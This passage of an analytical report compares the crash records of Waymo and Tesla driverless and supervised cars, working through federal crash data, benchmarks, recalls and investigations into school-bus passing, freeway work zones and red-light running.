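The benchmark also includes old cars without modern safety features. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) notes that the numbers might be less impressive against new cars with driver assistance. Swiss Re tested this by comparing Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, each two points lower than against all cars. Cars newer than that may do better, but the age of the average car accounts for little of the gap between Waymo and the benchmark.

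### Deaths

Waymo's driverless cars were in no fatal crashes before the end of 2024, but they were in at least two in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco struck several vehicles that had stopped at a junction, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other cars died. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then hit him, and he died. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but both belong in the comparison with human drivers, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault.

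They also expose a gap in the hub's data. Its percentages imply exactly one crash with a serious injury or death in the Phoenix area by the end of June 2026. That area includes both Tempe and Scottsdale, so the count must omit either the Tempe death or the serious injury that Waymo reported from Scottsdale in June. The police report on one may not have arrived in time, or the police may have rated the Scottsdale driver's injuries as less serious than Waymo did. Other cases will need the same check, including a July crash described in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). By Waymo's account, a car struck a pedestrian and then swerved into a Waymo coming the other way. Under the hub's rules, the worst injury in the sequence counts, even if the Waymo didn't cause it.

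The Institute's data show how many deaths to expect. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 271.3 million miles would be in about six. Two is fewer than six, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would sometimes be that lucky. If crashes happen independently, the chance of two or fewer when one expects six is

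e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 0.06

or about one in sixteen. This points in Waymo's favour but falls short of the usual standard of proof, and a third death would raise the chance to about 15%. Waymo itself says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison.

Waymo offers simulations in the meantime. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are good reason to expect fewer deaths from familiar causes such as speeding and drunk driving. The simulations can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make, because those mistakes don't occur in crashes between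 human drivers.

Real driving should show fairly soon whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than expected. By June 2026, Waymo was covering more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that would double its total in about sixteen months. If its cars had been in four fatal crashes by then, when twelve were expected, the probability of so few by chance would be less than 1%.

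## Tesla's crash record

Tesla's crash record covers three kinds of driving, while Waymo's covers only driving with no human driver in the car. Tesla customers have supervised Full Self-Driving in their own cars over billions of miles. In June 2025 Tesla opened its Austin taxi service with a safety monitor in every car, and since 22 January 2026 it has run some robotaxis without one. Only the robotaxi miles without a monitor are directly comparable with Waymo's, and Tesla has far fewer of them than of supervised miles. Many public claims about Tesla's safety, from both admirers and critics, use evidence about one kind of driving to judge another.

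### Customers' cars

Tesla publishes how far its customers drive between collisions while using Full Self-Driving, and compares this distance with a human benchmark. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* gives that benchmark as one minor collision every 229,000 miles and one major collision every 699,000. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, says Tesla now claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, which would be about one every 6.3 million miles.

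Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged such claims in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They drew on a Reuters investigation and made four statistical objections.

The first problem is that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but took its figure for human drivers from crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are more common. If two cars need a tow for every one whose airbags deploy, a fleet that drives like everyone else will appear to crash half as often. Federal data include a separate airbag category, so Tesla could have used the same measure for both.

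The senators also object that Tesla compares its cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. Comparing Teslas with one another avoids this problem. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with driver assistance engaged in the third quarter of 2025, and roughly one per 963,000 miles without it. The crash rate without driver assistance was still more than six times as high, but drivers choose when to engage the system and may do so on easier roads.

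The other two objections concern crashes that Tesla may not count. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. If the system steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over, swerves and hits another car six seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out. The 30-second window, however, includes crashes that drivers cause by themselves well after taking over. Tesla also relies on the car to transmit the data, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter. Tesla's safety report acknowledges that poor reception and damaged equipment can affect what it records.

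Tesla's executives stand by the comparison. The letter cites its finance chief's claim that a car using the system is "10x safer" and a chart from Musk showing 85% fewer crashes. Tesla still warns customers that they must supervise the car.

Federal reports offer a rough check on Tesla's crash count. Motorhead finds 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026. At May's pace of 29 million miles a day, customers would have driven about 7.9 billion miles with Full Self-Driving in that time, or 8.3 million miles per airbag crash. The true distance per crash may be longer, because the crash count includes the older Autopilot system but the mileage total does not. Tesla's figure for its own cars therefore looks plausible, though it omits crashes Tesla never learns about, and it is stronger than the human benchmark Tesla compares it with.

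Motorhead also finds that crashes are rising faster than mileage. But non-highway driving grew from 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. City streets are harder to drive on, so this shift could raise the average crash rate even if the software had improved on every kind of road.

Raw crash totals are also a poor guide to danger. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes in July, four of them fatal. At May's pace, customers would have driven about 900 million miles that month. The 2013 American death rate would predict about ten deaths over that distance. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further cases in November from federal records. Those records are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell what the system did and what the driver did.

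### A person and a system together

Even a flawless count would measure the driver and the system together, so estimating the system's own crash rate requires knowing what share of its dangerous mistakes drivers catch. Tesla claims about one major collision per 6.3 million miles. If that figure is accurate and the system caused every collision, and drivers catch eight of every nine dangerous mistakes, the system alone would crash about once every 700,000 miles, no better than Tesla's own benchmark for people. If drivers catch 99 in 100, it would crash about once every 63,000 miles. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real share. The letter quotes former Tesla workers who labelled video from customers' cars and described vehicles nearly striking children. Their accounts show that dangerous mistakes happen but not how often, and collision counts exclude near misses.

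The driver can also make things worse. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Depending on when the driver overrides the system, such a crash can count against it, just as the system's record benefits when a driver steps in and prevents a crash.

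### Robotaxis with a monitor

Critics have made the opposite kind of claim about Tesla's early robotaxis. In February, Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 crashes in Tesla's federal reports. The news site Electrek estimated from a chart in Tesla's accounts that the fleet had driven 800,000 miles. Tesla has not confirmed that estimate. Together, the two figures give 17.5 crashes per million miles, or about one every 57,000 miles.

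Commentators compared the robotaxis' crash rate with two estimates for human drivers. Tesla's benchmark is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and by that measure the robotaxis crashed four times as often as people. Gioino (2026) used this figure in Fortune, in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*. Compared with an estimate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, the robotaxis crashed nearly nine times as often. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* had already reported a ninefold rate in January, based on nine crashes in about 500,000 miles.

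The ninefold claim has two faults. It compares all the crashes Tesla had to report, even minor ones, with only the human crashes reported to police. It also seems to use the national rate for crashes, about 2 per million miles, instead of the rate for crashed vehicles, 3.3 per million miles. Correcting the rate alone lowers the ratio from nine to about five.

The Insurance Institute's study offers a way to correct the other fault. Teoh and colleagues judged 22% of reported Level 4 crashes to be police-reportable. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be

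17.5 × 0.22 ≈ 3.9 police-reportable crashes per million miles

compared with 4.06 for human drivers. On that assumption, the monitored robotaxis crashed about as often as people.

The 22% assumption may be too favourable to Tesla because it comes from crashes reported under the older, broader rule. Tesla's service opened after the rule had narrowed, so a larger share of its reported crashes should be serious enough to report to the police. Any share above 23% would make Tesla's rate worse than the human one. But the newer rule still covers a robotaxi that scrapes a kerb or a pole by itself, and Tesla reported several of those crashes.

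Tesla's crash narratives allow a more direct test. The company withheld all of them as confidential until May 2026, when it released 17 covering July 2025 to March 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them and attributes eight crashes to other road users, seven to the driving system and two to remote operators. The average speed was 5.9 miles an hour. In several cases another driver rear-ended a stationary Tesla, and in one a city bus's bicycle rack hit the side of a Tesla waiting at a red light. Electrek, which had criticised the company's secrecy for months, concluded in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* that most of the crashes were not the system's fault.

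Fifteen of the 17 crashes happened by the end of January, one more than the February count. The additional crash, in which a remote operator hit a construction barricade, was missing from the earlier reports. Over 800,000 miles, human drivers would have about 3.2 police-reportable crashes. Judging by the narratives, Tesla's comparable total might be as low as two, if only crashes with a reported injury count, or as high as seven, if every contact with another motor vehicle also counts, including the bus, a motor scooter and a parked tow truck. Tesla's rate is therefore between 2.5 and 8.8 per million miles, a range that includes the human rate of about 4. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, seven or more crashes would still happen by chance about one time in twenty. The data do not establish that the robotaxis crashed several times as often as human drivers.

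A comparison with Waymo's reports looks worse for Tesla. The Institute's sample contains 372 crashes of all kinds involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. The sample excludes crashes off public roads, so a fair comparison omits three Tesla crashes in parking lots or at their entrances. That leaves 12 crashes in 800,000 miles, or 15 per million, about twice Waymo's rate, even though Tesla reported under the narrower rule and had a monitor in each car. The cities differ and 12 is a small number, but both rates come from the same kind of report.

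The monitors may also have prevented some crashes, so the system's crash rate without them could be higher than any of these figures. Tesla has not published how often the monitors intervened.

The seven crashes that Alvarez attributes to the system include contacts with a chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole and the side of the parked tow truck. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped. In September 2025 a robotaxi turning into an Austin parking lot drove into a metal chain at 6 miles an hour, and in May 2026 another did the same in Dallas at 5. If fleet-data scaling works, further training should remove errors like this. Eight months of further training had not removed this error, but two crashes cannot show whether the cameras have a lasting weakness with chains or the training data still lacked examples of them.

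### Crashes under remote operators

Remote operators were driving in two of the 17 crashes. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, so its monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In the January barricade crash, the operator was driving at 9 miles an hour. Tesla had told lawmakers that its operators may drive a car remotely if they stay below 10 miles an hour, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026).

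A third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when a remote operator trying to free a car from a dead-end road drove it up a grassy slope into a hidden tree stump. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) noted that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision. However, crash reports leave out interventions that end safely. Operators may free hundreds of cars for each one they damage, but Tesla does not publish how many they free.

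By September, Motorhead had counted five such crashes. In four of them, the operator took over after the car had stopped or could not continue. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Waymo's remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. Waymo told Senator Markey about one exception, a function that moves a stuck car forward at 2 miles an hour, and said it had never used this outside training.

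These crashes count against Tesla's taxi service, because a passenger is no safer when a remote operator causes the crash. They are weaker evidence of how well the network drives, although operators usually took over because the network had failed to proceed. Remote recovery also doesn't disqualify Tesla's robotaxis from Level 4, since the stationary cars had apparently reached a safe stop by themselves.

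### Robotaxis without a monitor

In July 2026 Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Suppose that "notable" means police-reportable and that the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers. The expected number of crashes and the chance of having none are

4.06 × 0.38 ≈ 1.54

e^(−1.54) ≈ 0.21

A driver with an average human crash rate would therefore get the same clean result about one time in five. The claim is good news for Tesla but weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers.

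It also depends on the meaning of "notable", because Motorhead counts three driverless crashes in each month from May to July. The May crashes in Electrek's account were minor and involved the Houston stump, the Dallas chain, and a construction truck that reversed into a Tesla in Austin. In June an SUV backed into a Model Y in an Austin parking lot, and the Tesla was towed away. Tesla wrote in the crash report's narrative that its car had stopped, but another field in the report lists the car as backing up.

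James reports that Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile without releasing detailed safety data or a breakdown by city. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and counts nine driverless crashes in August and six in September. The post calls this a surge, but mileage grew faster than crashes. The table's mileages are approximate, and its last column shows the share of reported crashes that would have to be police-reportable for Tesla to match the human rate of 4.06.

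| Period | Reported crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Police-reportable crashes expected of people | Share that would match people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to January 2026 | 15 | 0.8 million | 19 | 3.2 | 22% |
| Driverless, to July | 9 | 0.4 million | 23 | 1.6 | 18% |
| Driverless, August and September | 15 | 1.6 million | 9 | 6.5 | 43% |
| All driverless | 24 | 2 million | 12 | 8.1 | 34% |

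The driverless crash rate fell by more than half after July, as fleet-data scaling predicts. If the true rate had stayed constant, there would have been only about a 4% chance of so many of the 24 crashes happening in the early miles. Late reports could still shrink the improvement, as the January barricade crash shows. Tesla also added cities during these months, so the later miles may have been easier or harder than the earlier ones.

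The best evidence in Tesla's favour is its low number of injury crashes. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that injured someone. It is probably the one in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 2.2 without the correction for unreported crashes, so human drivers would have had between four and seven over the same distance. If one is the full count, the chance of a count that low would be at most about 7% if Tesla's cars had injury crashes as often as human drivers. But Tesla was still keeping its driverless cars off faster routes in July, according to Electrek, and slower crashes injure fewer people.

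The newest reports concern the Cybercab. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, attributes half of its crashes to driverless cars in Austin and half to test cars with steering wheels and human supervisors in four cities. The driverless cars were all moving at about 5 miles an hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, while one of the test cars crashed at 53. The two reports disagree about injuries. Loynds describes a minor injury in a 5-mile-an-hour crash in Austin, while Webtekno places both reported injuries in faster tests with a driver. There are so few driverless injuries that reclassifying even one would change the comparison with human drivers.

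Tesla's announcement of 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December is even harder to use. If all of them were driverless, the fleet would have covered about 8 million in October and November, four times its previous total. That is physically possible, at about 100 miles a day for each of the 1,300 vehicles in the crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites. But some of those vehicles work in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla must keep a person on board, so the total probably includes supervised miles. Dividing September's 43 crashes, with and without monitors, by December's 10 million miles would give a low but meaningless rate of 4.3 per million, because the miles include two months whose crashes are missing.

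### What Tesla would need to disclose

Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies publish their mileage, fleet size, road types and operating conditions, along with the method behind any safety claim. They also want reports of dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. A petition to NHTSA (2026), for example, alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

For a fair comparison with Waymo, Tesla would also have to break down its miles and crashes by month, city and whether a monitor was on board, and state how often remote operators drive the cars. With those figures and the narratives, reviewers could apply the Institute's method to Tesla as they did to Waymo, without guessing what share of the crashes was police-reportable.

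The crash record for customers' cars does not include the share of dangerous mistakes that drivers catch. Tesla could estimate this share by replaying a sample of real takeovers in simulation as if the driver had done nothing. The result would depend on how realistically the simulated traffic reacted, but it would give some indication of how the same software might perform with no one in the driver's seat.

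Tesla may already have enough data to show whether its robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. Human drivers would have about 41 police-reportable crashes in 10 million miles. If most of Tesla's miles were driverless and its cars had only 20 such crashes over the same distance, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

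## How each system has failed and been repaired

Two fleets with the same crash rate can fail for different reasons and need different repairs. A car that didn't detect a stopped bus needs better sensing or training, but neither will help a car that detected the bus, stopped for it and then drove on. Waymo's recall filings and the federal investigations of Waymo and Tesla often contain enough detail to tell these two kinds of failure apart.

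### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and stay stopped until its red lights go off and its stop arm folds in. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta clearly detected a school bus but didn't stay stopped for it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove along its whole left side while children were getting off.

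Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The older rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned in 2017 that small software changes could introduce new failures like this one.

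Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. It filed the recall on 10 December, reporting 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the repair. Austin's school district had counted 19 by early December. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as writing that five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district in a letter that updates were in place. By 23 January the total was 23, according to Education Week (2026), so 14 violations came before the letter and nine in the eleven weeks after it, which included the winter holidays. A few of the nine may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the January ones did not.

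One of the January cases had a different cause. On the 12th, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading. The software had waited, as the update intended, until the agent gave it wrong information. Waymo would have needed better-trained agents, or a rule that a remote answer can't override stop arms the car has detected. Better prediction of the bus's intentions would not have helped.

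On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier repair was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency says most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

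The statement that most incidents came after the repair is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the fleet was driving roughly 2 million miles a week during that time. The period after the repair could be as long as fifty weeks, and by June the fleet was driving twice as far each week. Most incidents could therefore have come after the repair even if the rate per mile was much lower. The Austin counts are better evidence that the repair fell short in its first months. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which suggests that later changes worked, although some violations don't lead to citations, as with the first event in Waymo's own recall filing.

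Waymo also had a simpler remedy, which was to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. The Austin school district had asked it to do so, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Waymo thus departed from constrained deployment and kept its cars near school buses, relying on a repair that proved incomplete.

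### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has narrowed its operating domain three times after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering these zones in the spring of 2026. Six were in Phoenix in April, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed how it tracked closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

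The filing gives two causes. Sometimes the system failed to recognise the construction zone, and at other times it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. For example, a car might move through a gap in the cones to get away from a slow truck.

The 13 entries happened on only three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. When a human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may well read them correctly. But every Waymo with the same software is in effect the same driver, so a layout that confuses one car is likely to confuse those behind it. This makes a fault more dangerous while it lasts but also easier to find, and one update can remove it from every car.

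Waymo's June update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car when it detected it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new recall documents that Waymos were in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing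 traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. No one was hurt in any of the closed-lane incidents.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo has to show the department that its cars reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before freeway trips can resume in California. The department has set no date.

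According to Rivers's account of the documents, Waymo filed a recall on 19 November covering 4,488 vehicles. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth generation of the system, while the new one also includes the sixth. The company is still working on a permanent remedy, and the ban on freeway trips is the interim repair.

Outsiders cannot calculate whether the June update lowered the rate of these incidents, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage by month. But 11 incidents in under six weeks show that the update did not solve the problem. Waymo had tested on freeways for years before it carried passengers on them in November 2025. Some of that testing had a specialist at the wheel, who would naturally take over before the car reached the cones. This may be a case of the "false summit" that Waymo warns about in supervised driving.

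Waymo's repair for flooded roads followed the same order, with a restriction first and better software later. As with the school buses, the car detected the hazard but responded badly. On faster roads, it might slow down but not stop for water too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and NHTSA recorded the full remedy as still under development.

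### Officers and dark traffic lights

Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says it followed a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car appears to have followed the directions only while it could detect the officer.

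A human driver who stops for an officer knows that a passing van doesn't cancel the instruction. To respond the same way, a driving system has to remember who gave a signal, what it meant and what would end it. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall. It is too early to judge whether the update works.

During San Francisco's power cut on 20 December 2025, a precaution left Waymo cars waiting at junctions. Drivers are supposed to treat a junction with failed traffic lights as an all-way stop. Waymo said afterwards that its cars were built to do this and had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that the lights were out, and with much of the city dark, those requests piled up.

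Demand for remote assistance can rise suddenly. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. That is 400 requests an hour, which seven people can handle. If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, there are 9,600 requests an hour, and answering them takes 160 people. Remote assistance is therefore a good safeguard against problems that affect one car at a time, but not against those that affect the whole fleet at once.

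Waymo responded by giving the cars information about the outage so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but it also removes a check meant to catch mistakes, although the same kind of check caused the mistake in the Austin bus case.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

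Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If Waymo's account is right, the car reacted very well.

NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going that fast in the first place. Under steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount. In this case the fall was

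17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

and a car that started at √253, or about 16 miles an hour, would have stopped just in time. Real braking isn't perfectly steady, and the speeds are rounded, but the margin was evidently small. A careful local driver who sees a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars outside a school might well drive at 10. Quick reactions can't fully make up for a failure to expect children, and a comparison with a driver who starts at the same speed leaves that question out.

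The agency is also examining what the car did after the impact, which has been a concern since a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. It has not published a finding, and the case has not led to a recall.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility and at red lights

The main federal investigations of Tesla concern customers' cars, which a person is supposed to supervise. In October 2024, NHTSA opened one covering about 2.4 million Teslas. It cited four crashes in which Full Self-Driving was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system can detect that its cameras are impaired and respond properly.

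Critics of camera-only driving predicted this kind of crash, but four cases in a fleet that size don't show that Teslas have more of them than other cars. People also crash in glare and fog. The cases do show a weakness in supervision. A low sun, which wouldn't affect radar, can blind the cameras and the driver together, so the driver is least able to correct the system when it most needs correcting.

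A year later, in October 2025, the agency opened a second investigation, into whether about 2.9 million Teslas complied with traffic law. It started from 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had run red lights, including in six of the crashes. Others had crossed into oncoming lanes or driven straight on from a turn-only lane. Several of the red-light cases happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since acted to correct the problem there. Tesla did not explain how, but a repair aimed at one junction is closer to Waymo's practice than to waiting for the whole system to improve.

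Both sets of figures date from when the investigations opened. They are small compared with the billions of miles customers have driven with the system, but they leave out every red light where the driver braked in time.

Tesla had recalled Full Self-Driving over traffic law before. In 2022 it recalled nearly 54,000 cars because the software let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Engineers had written that behaviour as a feature, so they could fix it by switching it off. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because they could drive straight on from turn-only lanes, and updated their software. The 2025 investigation includes complaints of the same behaviour.

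In between, Tesla had replaced its hand-written planning code with a network trained largely on human driving, so a repair to the old code would not automatically have carried over. A network is also harder to repair. Many people roll through stop signs, so a network that imitates them will tend to do the same, and engineers can't fix this by deleting a line of code. They have to select clips of drivers who stop fully or penalise rolling stops in simulation, then check that the car hasn't begun to hesitate where it should go. Waymo's planning is also learned, and its school-bus fault shows how changing one learned behaviour can disturb another.

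The newest Tesla case concerns the robotaxis themselves and is so far only an allegation. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, claiming that Tesla's Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and records no crashes or injuries. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition and begin a full investigation.

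### What a map, a sensor or a checker could catch

Most of Waymo's failures happened where someone had temporarily changed the normal rules, such as a bus driver putting out a stop arm, a road crew closing a lane, or an officer directing traffic in place of the light. The cars often detected the relevant objects but misjudged how to respond to them. The Tesla investigations include more failures to follow permanent rules, such as red lights and lane markings, along with crashes in which the cameras may not have detected enough. Tesla's robotaxis have also driven into chains and a pole, which suggests poor perception. But some of Tesla's failures may also be errors of judgement, since a Tesla that drives straight on from a turn-only lane may have detected the arrow.

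The table gives a rough judgement of which safeguards could have helped in each case.

| Failure | Better map | Extra type of sensor | Validation layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo passes a stopped school bus | No | No; the car had detected the bus | Yes, if it checks the bus's signals itself |
| Waymo enters planned roadworks | Yes, if the map is current | Little | Only if something recognises the closure |
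| Waymo drives between cones to avoid another hazard | Sometimes | Little | Yes, if it treats the cones as a barrier |
| Waymo slows but doesn't stop for a flood | At known flood spots | No; the car had detected the water | Yes |
| Waymo forgets a hidden officer | No | No | Only if it remembers the signal |
| Waymo waits at dark traffic lights | Confirms that there should be lights | No | No; it might cause more waiting |
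| Waymo hits a child from behind an SUV | Marks the school and its hours | Little | Yes, if it enforces a lower speed there |
| Tesla crashes in glare, fog or dust | Little | Yes, especially radar | Little, if it uses the same cameras |
| Tesla runs a red light | Shows which light applies | No; only a camera can tell the colour | Yes, if the car reads the light correctly |
| Tesla speeds in a school zone (alleged) | Yes | No | Yes |

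An extra sensor would have helped in very few of these cases. But Waymo's cars already have lidar and radar, so its list leaves out any failures those sensors prevent and is not evidence that they are useless.

A validation layer looks useful in many more rows, but Waymo has one, and its cars still passed the buses. In principle, a rule that forbids a car to move while a stop arm is out is among the easiest to check. Waymo has not explained why its layer approved the paths. The layer may not have contained the rule, or it may have accepted the main system's conclusion that the car needed to get out of the way. In the January case, it may also have accepted the remote agent's "No".

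Maps are good at recording anything known in advance. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a complete and current list would have kept the cars away without any improvement in their driving. Maps can't help when a police car starts weaving across a freeway to slow traffic. Waymo's most dependable repair has been to stop running its cars on the roads or in the weather concerned. This works immediately, even if Waymo doesn't understand the fault, but the company provides fewer rides.

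### Why Waymo's list is longer

Waymo has more documented failures of driverless cars than Tesla, but this is weak evidence that its system is worse. It has driven vastly more without anyone at the wheel. During the nine weeks when the school-bus fault was in wide use, Waymo's fleet drove about 18 million miles and collected 12 citations. Suppose Tesla's robotaxis had exactly the same fault. Over the roughly 2 million driverless miles they had covered by the end of September 2026, the expected number of citations and the chance of having none would be

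12 × 2/18 ≈ 1.3

e^(−1.3) ≈ 0.27

so more than a quarter of the time, nobody would have cited a single Tesla. The chance would be higher still if Tesla's cars did less of their driving near schools at the start and end of the day.

In customers' cars, the person supervising can prevent such a violation, so there is nothing to record. Waymo's violations in Austin were discovered partly because the buses there have cameras that film passing cars.

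Waymo's recall filings also contain dated accounts of what went wrong and what its engineers changed, so outsiders can tell a prediction fault from a remote agent's mistake. Tesla withheld its robotaxi crash narratives until May 2026. A regulator that counted only known failures would therefore penalise the company that disclosed more of them. Counting how often a failure returns after its repair would be fairer, because it tests how well a company corrects its system. By that measure, Waymo's record is poor on freeways and mixed on school buses. Tesla's is harder to judge, although at least one of its repairs, for turn-only lanes, seems not to have lasted.

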